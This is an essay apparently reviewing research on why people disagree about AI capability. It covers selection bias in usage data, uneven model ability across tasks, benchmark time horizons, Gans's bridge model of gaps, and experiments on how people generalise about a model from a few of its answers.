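If heavy users think more highly of AI because they have learned to use it well, their results should improve with time. In its March study, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-term users' conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed. Some of this difference arose because the two groups chose different tasks, and among people doing the same narrowly defined task it fell to about three points. It was about four points once the researchers also allowed for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

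An advantage of three to five points could hardly turn a sceptic into an enthusiast by itself. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded. Experienced users may state what they want more clearly, which would make success easier for Claude to recognise even if the answers were no better.

The larger problem is that people who dislike Claude stop using it. Anthropic acknowledges that its data leave out people who signed up a year ago and have since left. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, of whom 400 think the model is capable and 600 do not. Over six months, 100 of the first group and 400 of the second leave. Of the 500 who remain, 300 think the model is capable, so the favourable share has risen from 40% to 60%, though nobody has changed their mind.

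Karpathy's explanation has the same problem. He treats use as the cause of a high opinion, but a high opinion also leads people to pay, keep going after a bad answer and attempt harder tasks. Occupation could produce both the use and the opinion, since a programmer has more reason to use a coding agent and more colleagues who praise it.

Following the same people over time helps only partly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) tracks accounts from the month they opened. After six months, people were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. But the number of kinds of task someone has ever tried can only go up, and OpenAI left out people who sent no messages in the first 28 days. ChatGPT also improved during those months, which may be why people used it more.

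Anthropic linked survey answers to usage records for about 9,700 Claude users. Those who more often handed over whole tasks said that AI could do a larger share of their work. Anthropic suggests that people who delegate may learn what the model can do, or that people who already trust it may delegate more. Workers with at least 15 years in their job estimated the share of their work AI could do at roughly ten percentage points lower than workers in their first year did. Many respondents said that AI lacked the judgement their work requires.

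### An experiment that could separate the causes

Randomised trials can show whether skill improves people's results with a model, but testing whether use changes their opinion of AI would take a different experiment. Researchers could recruit people who use only free chatbots and ask them how well AI does a range of tasks today. They would then give a random half a frontier agent for three months and ask everyone again. Random assignment would make the two halves about equal in enthusiasm and occupation at the start.

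The researchers would have to compare everyone they had assigned, including people who never opened the agent or soon gave up. Otherwise the results would leave out people who quit because they were disappointed, as the usage records do. If 60% of the people offered the agent used it, and the average rating among everyone offered it ended six points above the average in the other half, the effect on those who used it would be about ten points. This assumes that the offer had no effect on people who ignored it, and that nobody in the other half bought an agent.

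The researchers would also assign the work, to test the two parts of Karpathy's explanation separately. Half of each group might build a small program and the other half plan a holiday. If he is right, the frontier agent should raise opinions much more among those building a program. People without technical training could take part, since an agent can write the code for them. Karpathy passed on a suggestion that OpenClaw, an agent that became popular early in 2026, made such an impression because it gave many non-technical people their first experience of the latest agentic models. But those people had chosen to try it, so their reaction cannot show how people who had not would react.

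The experiment should also ask participants to predict whether the agent will succeed at particular tasks, and then have the agent attempt them. Three months with an agent might raise people's opinion of it without making them better at predicting when it will fail.

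## Tests of the models: uneven ability and its causes

Model failures are hard to predict because two tasks that look alike to a person can differ greatly in difficulty for the model. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between tasks a model can and cannot do well a "jagged frontier" because it does not follow the order of difficulty that people expect.

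Their experiment involved 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task without AI to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

Some of the consultants worked through 18 tasks that the researchers judged to be within GPT-4's abilities, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands it should invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet alone suggested the wrong answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss the details in the interviews that corrected it. About 84% of the consultants without AI answered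 correctly, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with GPT-4.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are out of date. They also don't measure how often consultants meet a task outside the frontier, because the researchers deliberately chose one that GPT-4 would fail. But both assignments were ordinary consulting work, and a consultant would have had no obvious way to tell that GPT-4 would help with one and do harm in the other.

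### Uneven ability in late 2026

Current agents are just as uneven within a single job. In OpenAI's November figures, agents doing the work of AI researchers had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs and a 25% success rate at writing the code that serves models to users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the figures cover 1 August to 18 October and count only tasks that the agents finished without human help.

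The overall success rate for such agents therefore depends heavily on what people ask them to do. If half the requests were for monitoring and half for serving code, the agents would succeed 52% of the time. If researchers then learned to write most of the serving code themselves, and monitoring rose to 80% of requests, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

OpenAI reported that agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Better agents probably account for some of this rise, but OpenAI similarly warned that researchers may also have changed what they delegated.

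OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly but also complain about them. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that the median respondent in a survey of 101 people said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, although Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A journalist could quote these answers accurately in either an enthusiastic article or a scornful one.

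Models were also weakest at judgement in METR's latest tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported results on longer and more open-ended work than METR had used before. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile, the length of task the best models can finish has kept doubling about every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports.

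Models can be uneven even across questions of the same form. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 variants of 19 models on 155 open-ended scientific problems, such as proposing an experiment to detect a new force of nature. For each problem, a model had to produce as many different ideas as it could, until one was too similar to an earlier idea or made too little sense. The strongest models produced very long lists for some questions and very short ones for others, while the weakest did consistently badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed-matter physics but worse in nanoscience, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best at neuroscience but weaker at fundamental physics.

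These models are old now, and the scoring exaggerates their unevenness. One bad idea ends a run, so luck alone would produce lists of very different lengths. A model with the same one-in-twenty chance of a bad idea on every question would average 19 good ideas per question. But it would fail within its first five ideas on about 23% of questions and produce at least 40 good ones on about 13%. The differences between scientific fields are somewhat better evidence of uneven ability, because each field's average covers many questions.

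### What the length of a task leaves out

METR's time horizon uses the time a task takes a person to measure how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026) examined that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the models hardly changed as human time rose from about two minutes to about half an hour. Outside that range, it rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases are tenfold.

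On these tasks, models were about as likely to succeed at a half-hour job as at a two-minute one, though most people would consider the half-hour job much harder.

The kind of task matters even more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated how long a task AI can complete with 80% success, using both benchmarks and records of work inside OpenAI and Google. For the companies' own models, the benchmark estimate was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. For the strongest models available on 1 September, his benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore have been about 12 minutes.

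Naam blames benchmark design. A test that a computer can mark needs a clear definition of success, so designers tend to choose clear-cut tasks and leave out the messier ones that fill a working day. Requiring 80% success also makes a large difference. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, so a horizon based on 50% success would be a few hours, still far below the working week in METR's tests.

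But some of this gap may reflect the requests rather than the agents. Benchmark designers try to make sure that a task is possible and includes the necessary information, whereas a researcher may ask an agent for something that cannot work. If more than one request in five were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length. Critics have raised this problem with Naam, who still considers the charts badly misleading. He is right that a benchmark horizon is a poor estimate of how long an agent can work unsupervised in an office, but the internal figures are also an imperfect measure of ability.

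### Why ability is uneven

Most explanations of the jagged frontier involve the training data, reinforcement learning, the developers' commercial priorities or the way software splits text before a model receives it. The evidence for these explanations varies a good deal.

The training data contain far more about some subjects than others, with a great many examples of common programming languages and very few of, say, a small insurance company's internal forms. More practice should improve performance, and one older experiment shows how strong the effect can be. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A person who had mastered the cipher would find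 little difference between the two kinds of message, because the procedure is the same.

A model may also learn only the parts of a skill that its training rewards. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, studied this with small neural networks and an invented game. Each round presents a board with weights in five slots, and the network must predict what type of board will come next. The odds of each type depend on a hidden switch. A heavy total in slot 1 turns the switch on, a light total turns it off, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. The network needs to work out the total in slot 1 and remember the state of the switch, but not the totals in the other four slots.

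Once the network was trained, Tsiokos used a simple classifier to try to read all five totals from its internal numbers. The classifier recovered the total in slot 1 on 97–98% of boards, compared with 5–10% for each of the other slots. The network had learned the arithmetic that the game required but little of the rest.

Its predictions were uneven too. They were almost perfect on ordinary games, but the odds were wrong by about 25 percentage points on some sequences that Tsiokos constructed as tests. A network with the switch in the wrong position would make an error of that size. Misreadings of single boards clustered near the totals at which the switch changes. Supplying the exact totals reduced these misreadings, though some failures remained. The experiment shows that partial learning can cause unevenness in a small network, but Tsiokos leaves open whether the same happens in larger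 systems.

Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that adjusts a model towards answers that scored well, probably explains more of the current pattern. A program can score code by running tests on it, or a calculation by comparing the result with a known answer, and can easily repeat this millions of times. No program can score the quality of a new research direction, and the people who choose it may not know for a year whether it was a good one. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes gains in programming and mathematics to this kind of training.

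The link between reinforcement learning and better results in these subjects is well established. It is less certain that this training explains why models are so much weaker at judgement, because programming and mathematics also have plenty of training data and customers willing to pay. OpenAI's figures also do not fully fit the explanation. Serving code is easier to test automatically than a judgement about whether a training run looks healthy, yet the agents did far better at monitoring runs than at programming. Perhaps the code had to work with private systems unlike anything in the training data, or the programming tasks were longer.

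A developer could test the explanation by training two copies of a model with equal effort, one on problems that a program scores and the other on problems that experts score. If the second copy's judgement still improved little, the shortage of automatic scoring could not be the main reason for the model's weak judgement.

Commercial priorities are harder to study because developers publish little about how they divide their training effort. Karpathy's point about business customers remains a conjecture, but it is plausible, since a company that wants to sell a programming agent has good reason to collect code and build automatic tests for it. Commercial demand would then affect a model's abilities largely through the training data and the reinforcement learning.

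Splitting text into tokens causes a narrower set of failures. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character, and the model receives only a number for each one. If a common word is a single token, its number doesn't show how many e's the word contains, and the model can learn the spelling only from other text. This makes questions about letters harder for a model than they look. Tokenization cannot fully explain why the voice mode miscounted the e's in "seventeen" after spelling the word correctly, and it does not explain why METR's staff found the models' evaluations useless.

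### Gans's model of the gaps

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers a way to calculate how often people run into a model's weaknesses. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, compares the range of possible tasks to a bridge whose pylons are tasks for which the AI has the correct answer. Between two pylons, the AI estimates from the nearest correct answers it has, and its estimates are least reliable in the middle of a long span, where a plank would sag most.

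If the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, an engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why passengers who arrive at a bus stop at random tend to wait longer than half the average interval between buses, since they are more likely to arrive during a long interval.

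The effect is stronger if the pylons stand at random. If λ is the average number of pylons per metre, the mean gap is 1/λ, so a density of 0.2 pylons per metre gives a mean gap of 5 metres. For a walker at a random point, the next pylon ahead and the last pylon behind are each 1/λ away on average, because random placement gives no information about where they are. The span under the walker therefore has a mean length of 2/λ, or 10 metres.

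Gans derives the same result by weighting each gap by its length. Gap lengths x have probability density λe^(−λx). A walker's chance of being in a gap is proportional to the gap's length, so the length of the gap the walker is in has density λ²xe^(−λx), which has mean 2/λ.

In general, the mean gap that a walker experiences is (1 + c²)/λ, where c is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. On the first bridge, the gaps have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, so c is 0.6 and the walker's mean gap is 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. With random placement, c is 1, so the walker's average is twice the engineer's. If the spacing is perfectly even, c is 0 and the two averages match.

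The same ratios apply to errors. Under Gans's assumptions, the average squared error within a gap is one sixth of the gap's length. If pylons were placed at random, a benchmark that weighted every gap equally would therefore show an average error of 1/(6λ), while users would experience 1/(3λ), twice as much.

Gans uses the bridge model to explain why larger and better-trained models still fail in surprising places. He treats scaling as an increase in the density of pylons. Doubling the number on the first bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and halves the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.4 metres. But the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans, which are still four times as long as the shorter ones. Errors fall everywhere, but their relative unevenness stays the same. Moving the original pylons to make every span 5 metres long would have removed the unevenness without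 adding any pylons.

Gans's bridge also shows how two sensible people could reach opposite verdicts on the same AI. If neither will risk a span longer than 6 metres, someone who cannot see the pylons has good reason to stay off the bridge, even though the engineer's average span of 5 metres suggests it is safe. Someone who can see the pylons will use the 2-metre spans and avoid the rest. Gans argues that even sophisticated users can take a long time to learn where the pylons are, because real tasks differ in so many ways.

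### How well the model's assumptions hold

Gans chose a simplified model that he could solve, and does not present it as a realistic account of how language models work. The model places tasks along a line, unlike real tasks, but this matters less than it might seem because people are still more likely to land in large gaps than in small ones when there are several dimensions.

The assumption that people's tasks are spread evenly over the bridge is much more doubtful. Many people ask about the same things, and models often have the most text to learn from on those subjects. If a walker spent 80% of the distance on the short spans, the experienced average would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 metres, and the engineer's figure of 5 would be too pessimistic. Someone who asks for recipes and help with letters may therefore see fewer failures than a benchmark predicts, and a domain specialist with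 unusual questions may see more. Benchmarks may not give every gap equal weight either. FrontierMath's problems were chosen to be very hard, so a model's score there may well be lower than its success rate on the mathematics most people need.

The claim that scaling preserves unevenness depends on where the new pylons go. In the basic model they appear at random, with the same density everywhere, so the relative unevenness cannot change. Developers can instead look for the worst failures and collect data to correct them, which would make the spacing more even, or keep adding pylons where customers pay most, which could make it less even. Gans discusses the first approach and notes that if density varied, some regions would stay hard even for very large models.

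In the model, extra pylons also never make the AI worse at any task, but Mathur and colleagues list earlier research in which real, larger models did worse on certain tests and more reasoning lowered accuracy. A real model can also fail at a task when it has all the necessary information, as Tsiokos's networks sometimes did when given the exact totals.

Even if relative unevenness survives scaling, it might stop mattering to many users. Doubling the number of pylons reduces the bridge's longest span to 4 metres, so a person who accepts spans of up to 6 metres can cross the whole bridge without knowing where any pylon stands, while a person who accepts only 3 metres still has to avoid most of it. Someone drafting a party invitation and someone calculating a drug dose could therefore disagree about whether the latest model is reliable enough, and both could be right about their own work.

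Researchers could test Gans's explanation by collecting a large random sample of the tasks people bring to a chatbot and giving them to several generations of models. They would compare the error rate on the worst tenth of task types with the average error rate. If the two fell in proportion, scaling would be leaving the relative unevenness intact, as Gans predicts. If the error rate on the worst tenth fell faster, it would mean developers were filling the largest gaps.

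## Experiments on how people generalise from a few answers

People usually judge what a chatbot can do from a handful of answers, often ones that somebody else has posted, rather than from a large sample of tasks. Since 2023, researchers have run several experiments on how people generalise from so few answers.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such guesses. Participants in their online survey first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and covered subjects such as law, literature and mathematics.

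Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalisation function" for the rule people use to predict, from one of a model's answers, how it will answer another question. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability that a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and asked mostly about those. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. A method that used only whether the first answer was correct did so 60% of the time. People seem to generalise consistently enough for a program to learn the pattern. According to BERT's predictions, they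 also revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

### How a better model can do worse

A benchmark gives every model the same questions. People give different models different questions, depending on what they think each one can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a model's performance in use as

Σₓ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the proportion of the questions people give to model f that are question x, and t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not. A better model has more 1s. But it may also tempt people into asking things it still gets wrong, which changes h.

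They illustrate this with two imaginary models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Suppose a user recognises the first model's limits, asks it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The same user assumes the second model is good at mathematics in general, asks it 100 questions on each of the three subjects, and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The second model is more capable, but its success rate in use is 67% instead of 100%.

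Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −c, the first model is worth 100 to the user and the second is worth 200 − 100c, so the second is better when c is below 1. Someone thinking up names for a café loses almost nothing from a bad suggestion and should prefer the second model, but an engineer calculating the load on a beam would be safer with the first.

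Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible whenever one model can do everything another can, provided that neither is perfect or useless, but the proof does not show that it is common. They also found cases of people generalising too far. Participants who saw that an unnamed model had correctly followed players swapping positions in a football match became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle. When given both puzzles, Meta's Llama-2 70B solved the first and failed the second.

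To look for the pattern more generally, the researchers scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, for a user willing to rely on a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong. But for a user who insists on 99% confidence, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, 0.392.

That last difference is tiny, and the expectations in this calculation came from BERT. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted that the model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. Scores near 0.38 and 0.39 mean that people put the chance of a correct answer to those questions at slightly over 60%, whichever model they were judging. The result is better evidence that people fail to foresee any model's errors than that they misjudge GPT-4 in particular.

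### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people may predict an AI's performance using whatever predicts human performance, which they call human projection. In mathematics, people would assume that a problem is hard for an AI because it is hard for people. In their model, a person perceives the problem's difficulty for the AI as λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI), where λ runs from 0 for no projection to 1 for complete projection.

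One study used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty for people by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average adult. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so a problem's difficulty for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would miss it.

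The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on a selection of these problems, with a bonus for accuracy, and 222 others to predict the success of a randomly chosen person. Everyone attempted each problem before making a prediction. On average, the first group gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of success, which was very close to its actual success rate. But their predictions averaged about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of adults who failed a problem, predictions fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and nearly 7 points for a person.

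These people overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. The two errors nearly cancelled out, so they would have seemed very well informed in a survey that asked for a single overall rating. The same could be true of the American adults who broadly agreed with Anthropic's staff about what AI can do today.

The gentler slope for ChatGPT may mean that participants pictured it as a person who is very good at mathematics, rather than that they only partly projected human difficulty onto it. Dreyfuss and Raux checked this by picking out the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. This group's predictions for a person fell with difficulty at almost the same rate as everyone else's predictions for ChatGPT.

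In the second part of the experiment, participants predicted whether ChatGPT had solved one of the hardest problems, saw how it had done on a different problem, and predicted again. The estimates imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest, and that a failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. A problem's difficulty for humans did not predict ChatGPT's results, so participants had no good reason to treat the easy and hard cases differently, though they could hardly have known that.

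The experiment tested only half of the theory, because participants made predictions only about hard problems. Raux (2023) explains in the preregistered plan, *Human learning about AI performance*, that expectations for easy problems were already above 90% and had little room to rise. So the results cannot show whether success on a hard problem makes people expect more on easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux also acknowledge that people may generalise directly between problems of similar difficulty, which could account for some of the 13 points. This would have reduced the result for failures, so the 5 points may be an underestimate.

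### One easy failure, one hard success

These reactions would be sensible if ChatGPT were a person. Suppose, in an invented example, that an agent is equally likely to be able or weak. An able agent gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak agent gets 60% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones right.

In this example, an able agent fails 5% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, while a weak agent fails 40% of easy questions and 90% of hard ones. Failing an easy question lowers the chance that an agent is able from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 11%. Failing a hard question lowers it only to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.90), or 31%, because able agents often fail hard questions too.

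Now suppose that an able agent gets 80% of both kinds of question right and a weak one 40%. A failure on either kind then leaves a 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.60), or 25%, chance that the agent is able. ChatGPT 3.5 was closer to this second case, since its success rate hardly varied with how hard the questions were for people.

| What a person sees | Chance of an able agent if human difficulty matters | Chance if ability shows equally on both |
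|---|---:|---:|
| Easy failure | 11% | 25% |
| Hard failure | 31% | 25% |
| Easy success | 61% | 67% |
| Hard success | 86% | 67% |

By the same rule, a person who sees an agent solve one hard question would take it as a sign of general ability. Weak agents solve only a tenth of hard questions, so the chance that an agent that solves one is able is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10), or 86%. The person would also raise the agent's expected success on easy questions from 78% to 90%, without having seen it attempt any. Seeing an agent fail an easy question would lower its expected success on hard questions from 35% to 16%.

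Two people could therefore reason in the same way and reach opposite verdicts. Someone who has seen a chatbot only miscount the letters in a word puts the chance that it is capable at 11%, while someone who has seen it only solve a hard mathematics problem puts the chance at 86%. If ability shows equally on both kinds of question, they should have said 25% and 67%, a much smaller disagreement.

Sharing their evidence would help the two people more than correcting their assumption about difficulty. Once they had both seen the easy failure and the hard success, each would estimate 43%, and the correct figure would be 40%. This assumes that the same model gave both answers, whereas the voice mode and the programming agent that Karpathy compared used different models.

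### Learning from 60 results

In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux studied whether people correct their assumptions with practice. Participants gave 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had solved it. Half the problems were easy for people, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard for people, who solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of both kinds, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. At the end, participants decided who would handle ten more problems of each kind.

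In the researchers' theory, someone who projects human difficulty completely can never settle on this policy. When the AI beats people on hard problems, that person concludes that it has more ability and so must beat them on easy problems too. The person therefore gives the AI either all the problems or none of them.

To vary the amount of projection, the researchers presented the AI in two ways. Some participants saw "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and sample answers that appeared on the screen as if someone were typing them. Others saw a nameless "black box", which the instructions described in neutral language. Of the 59 people who had Morgan, 34% gave the AI all the final problems, compared with 15% of the 58 who had the black box. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the black box group.

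The first comparison amounts to about 20 people against 9, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. An earlier sample of 309 people also gave everything to the black box less often than to Morgan, which makes the finding more credible. But the black box did not lead more people to the best policy in that sample, so only the second, smaller sample supports the rise from 55% to 73%. For the second sample, the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" level because they thought that earlier participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people.

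Giving the AI every problem was also only a small mistake. Out of 20 final problems, the AI would solve 13.2 on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy and 10.1 if people did them all. The mistake was also hard to detect. If a participant split the 30 easy practice problems equally between people and the AI, the AI would do at least as well as people about three times in ten by luck alone. Some of those who relied on Morgan for everything may therefore have drawn a fair conclusion from unlucky results. But such luck would affect both presentations equally, so it is a poor explanation for the difference between them.

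### A parenting chatbot's mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux ran a third experiment on Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData, a parenting website created by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey compares a parent's question with a list of prepared ones and shows the answer to the closest match. People have checked all the answers in advance, so its mistakes are mostly good answers to the wrong question.

The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real conversations with Dewey, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. In the useless answers, half of the participants saw misunderstandings that a reasonable person might have made, and half saw stranger ones. For example, when asked for the best brand of car seat, Dewey had once made the reasonable kind of mistake by explaining where in the car to install a seat, and once made the stranger kind by discussing brands of baby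 food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of mistake equally useless.

Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the strange mistakes than after the reasonable ones. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, but none of the other experiments recorded what participants did with a real product.

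It is less clear that these parents made a mistake. They knew little about how Dewey worked and had seen only five conversations, although Dewey does answer most questions usefully, and Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange error is a worse sign in a person than in a system that matches text. The parents may also have thought, reasonably, that a user can get from a near miss to a useful answer by rewording the question, but can't tell what went wrong from an answer about baby food.

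Dreyfuss and Raux do not call human projection an error. For someone who knows little about an AI, knowledge of people may lead to a decent estimate sooner than learning about the AI one task at a time. How well this works depends on the model. With the AI systems that Fithian analysed, someone who projected human difficulty onto them would wrongly expect many more failures on half-hour tasks than on two-minute ones, but would correctly expect more on tasks that take all day.

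### An experiment that found no clear effect

If people hold easy failures against an AI, they should be less willing to pay for one that fails at easy tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this preregistered prediction with 577 American adults and found no significant difference in willingness to pay.

Their AI tool drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched it attempt ten, ranging from a chain of three boxes to larger diagrams with branches. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them, always either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. A random price determined whether a bid was high enough, so participants did best by bidding what they thought the chance was worth.

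The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People bid about the same whether they had seen failures on easy diagrams (23 cents on average) or hard ones (25 cents), and the gap could easily have arisen by chance.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. Its margin of error includes differences of a few cents, and two extra errors lowered bids by only two or three cents. On a questionnaire about how useful participants found AI, easy errors did lower opinions significantly more than hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues made dozens of comparisons in that analysis, and although they corrected for this, the result needs a new test.

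They suggest that people care about whether an AI's failures match their expectations and how clearly they can see where it fails. A calculator's abilities are very different from a person's, but people readily use one because they know what it does. The participants had watched ten attempts in which every failure fell at one end of the scale, and then seen a summary, so they did not need to guess the tool's general ability from one surprising answer, as Dreyfuss and Raux's participants did.

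How the researchers measured bids may matter just as much, because they averaged each person's bids over simple and complex diagrams. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, so their average might not change. A person free of human projection would then produce the null result that Anthis and colleagues found, but so might a person who projected a little and learned quickly. Distinguishing between the two would require comparing bids for simple and complex diagrams separately.

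The range of difficulty was also narrower, since most adults could draw even the largest of these diagrams with a little patience. In Dreyfuss and Raux's comparison of failures, about 9% of people got the easy problems wrong and 77% got the hard ones wrong, so failing an easy problem there must have looked much worse.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. People seem to judge an AI by human standards when they have seen very little of it, and to do so less when its failures follow a pattern they can see. Anthis and colleagues propose testing this by making the pattern hard to notice, for instance by having the tool fail whenever a label contains an unusual character. Ordinary chatbots' failures are probably more like these than like failures on ten diagrams in order of size.

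### One general ability or several

A single answer can change someone's opinion of a whole model only if that person thinks its abilities are related. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues found in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (January 2023) that people expect this of an AI more than of a person. They had 203 online workers answer sets of trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AIs whose accuracy on each topic was close to that of the human partners.

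Workers who received no feedback thought that the AI had scored 3.0 points higher than they had, out of 12, and that a human partner had scored 0.8 higher. The other workers learned their partner's real score after every set, but they still expected the AI's abilities in the four topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's. The real correlations were similar. When a weak AI's first scores disappointed them, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had already underestimated it.

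Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. It can be reconciled with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most answers have no effect on what people expect elsewhere, because Kelly's workers saw a score out of 12 each time, while Vafa's participants saw only one answer. Someone can believe that an AI is about equally good at everything and still think that one answer about a television comedy is weak evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux add that people probably see mathematics as closer to physics than to literature, which would also explain why only some answers influence expectations.

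### Whether AI specialists do the same

None of these experiments recruited AI specialists as a group. The participants were online workers and, in the Dewey experiment, parents. Kelly and colleagues note that people who regularly work with an AI might think differently, and leave that question to later research.

The closest evidence compares ordinary users with more and less AI experience. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 Americans to make nine economic choices and then predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. With 100 tokens to share with a stranger, participants gave away 27 on average and expected GPT-4o to give 32, but it gave 49. They also tended to expect GPT-4o to share their own tastes, such as generosity or a willingness to gamble. More experience with AI did not clearly reduce this tendency or make the predictions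 more accurate.

He and colleagues studied the projection of preferences, and people might find it easier to unlearn a false belief about difficulty. Their participants used AI on only two days a week on average, so even the experienced ones were mostly far from being specialists. The result still makes it doubtful that familiarity alone would be enough.

Carlini's *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023) is an online game in which anyone, specialist or not, can forecast how GPT-4 will do on various questions. Carlini suspected that most people who speak confidently about what language models can and cannot do don't know what current models can do. Players can discover their own mistakes, but comparing specialists with lay people would require knowing who was playing.

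Specialists might well avoid half of the bias, because someone who knows how a model splits text into tokens will infer little about its general ability from a miscounted letter. But that knowledge does not stop them from reading too much into success on hard problems, which they see often because they build benchmarks out of problems that few people can solve. In the invented example, a specialist who ignored the easy failure but judged the hard success by human standards would put the chance of an able agent at 86%. Even if it was right to ignore the failure, the success alone would justify only 67%.

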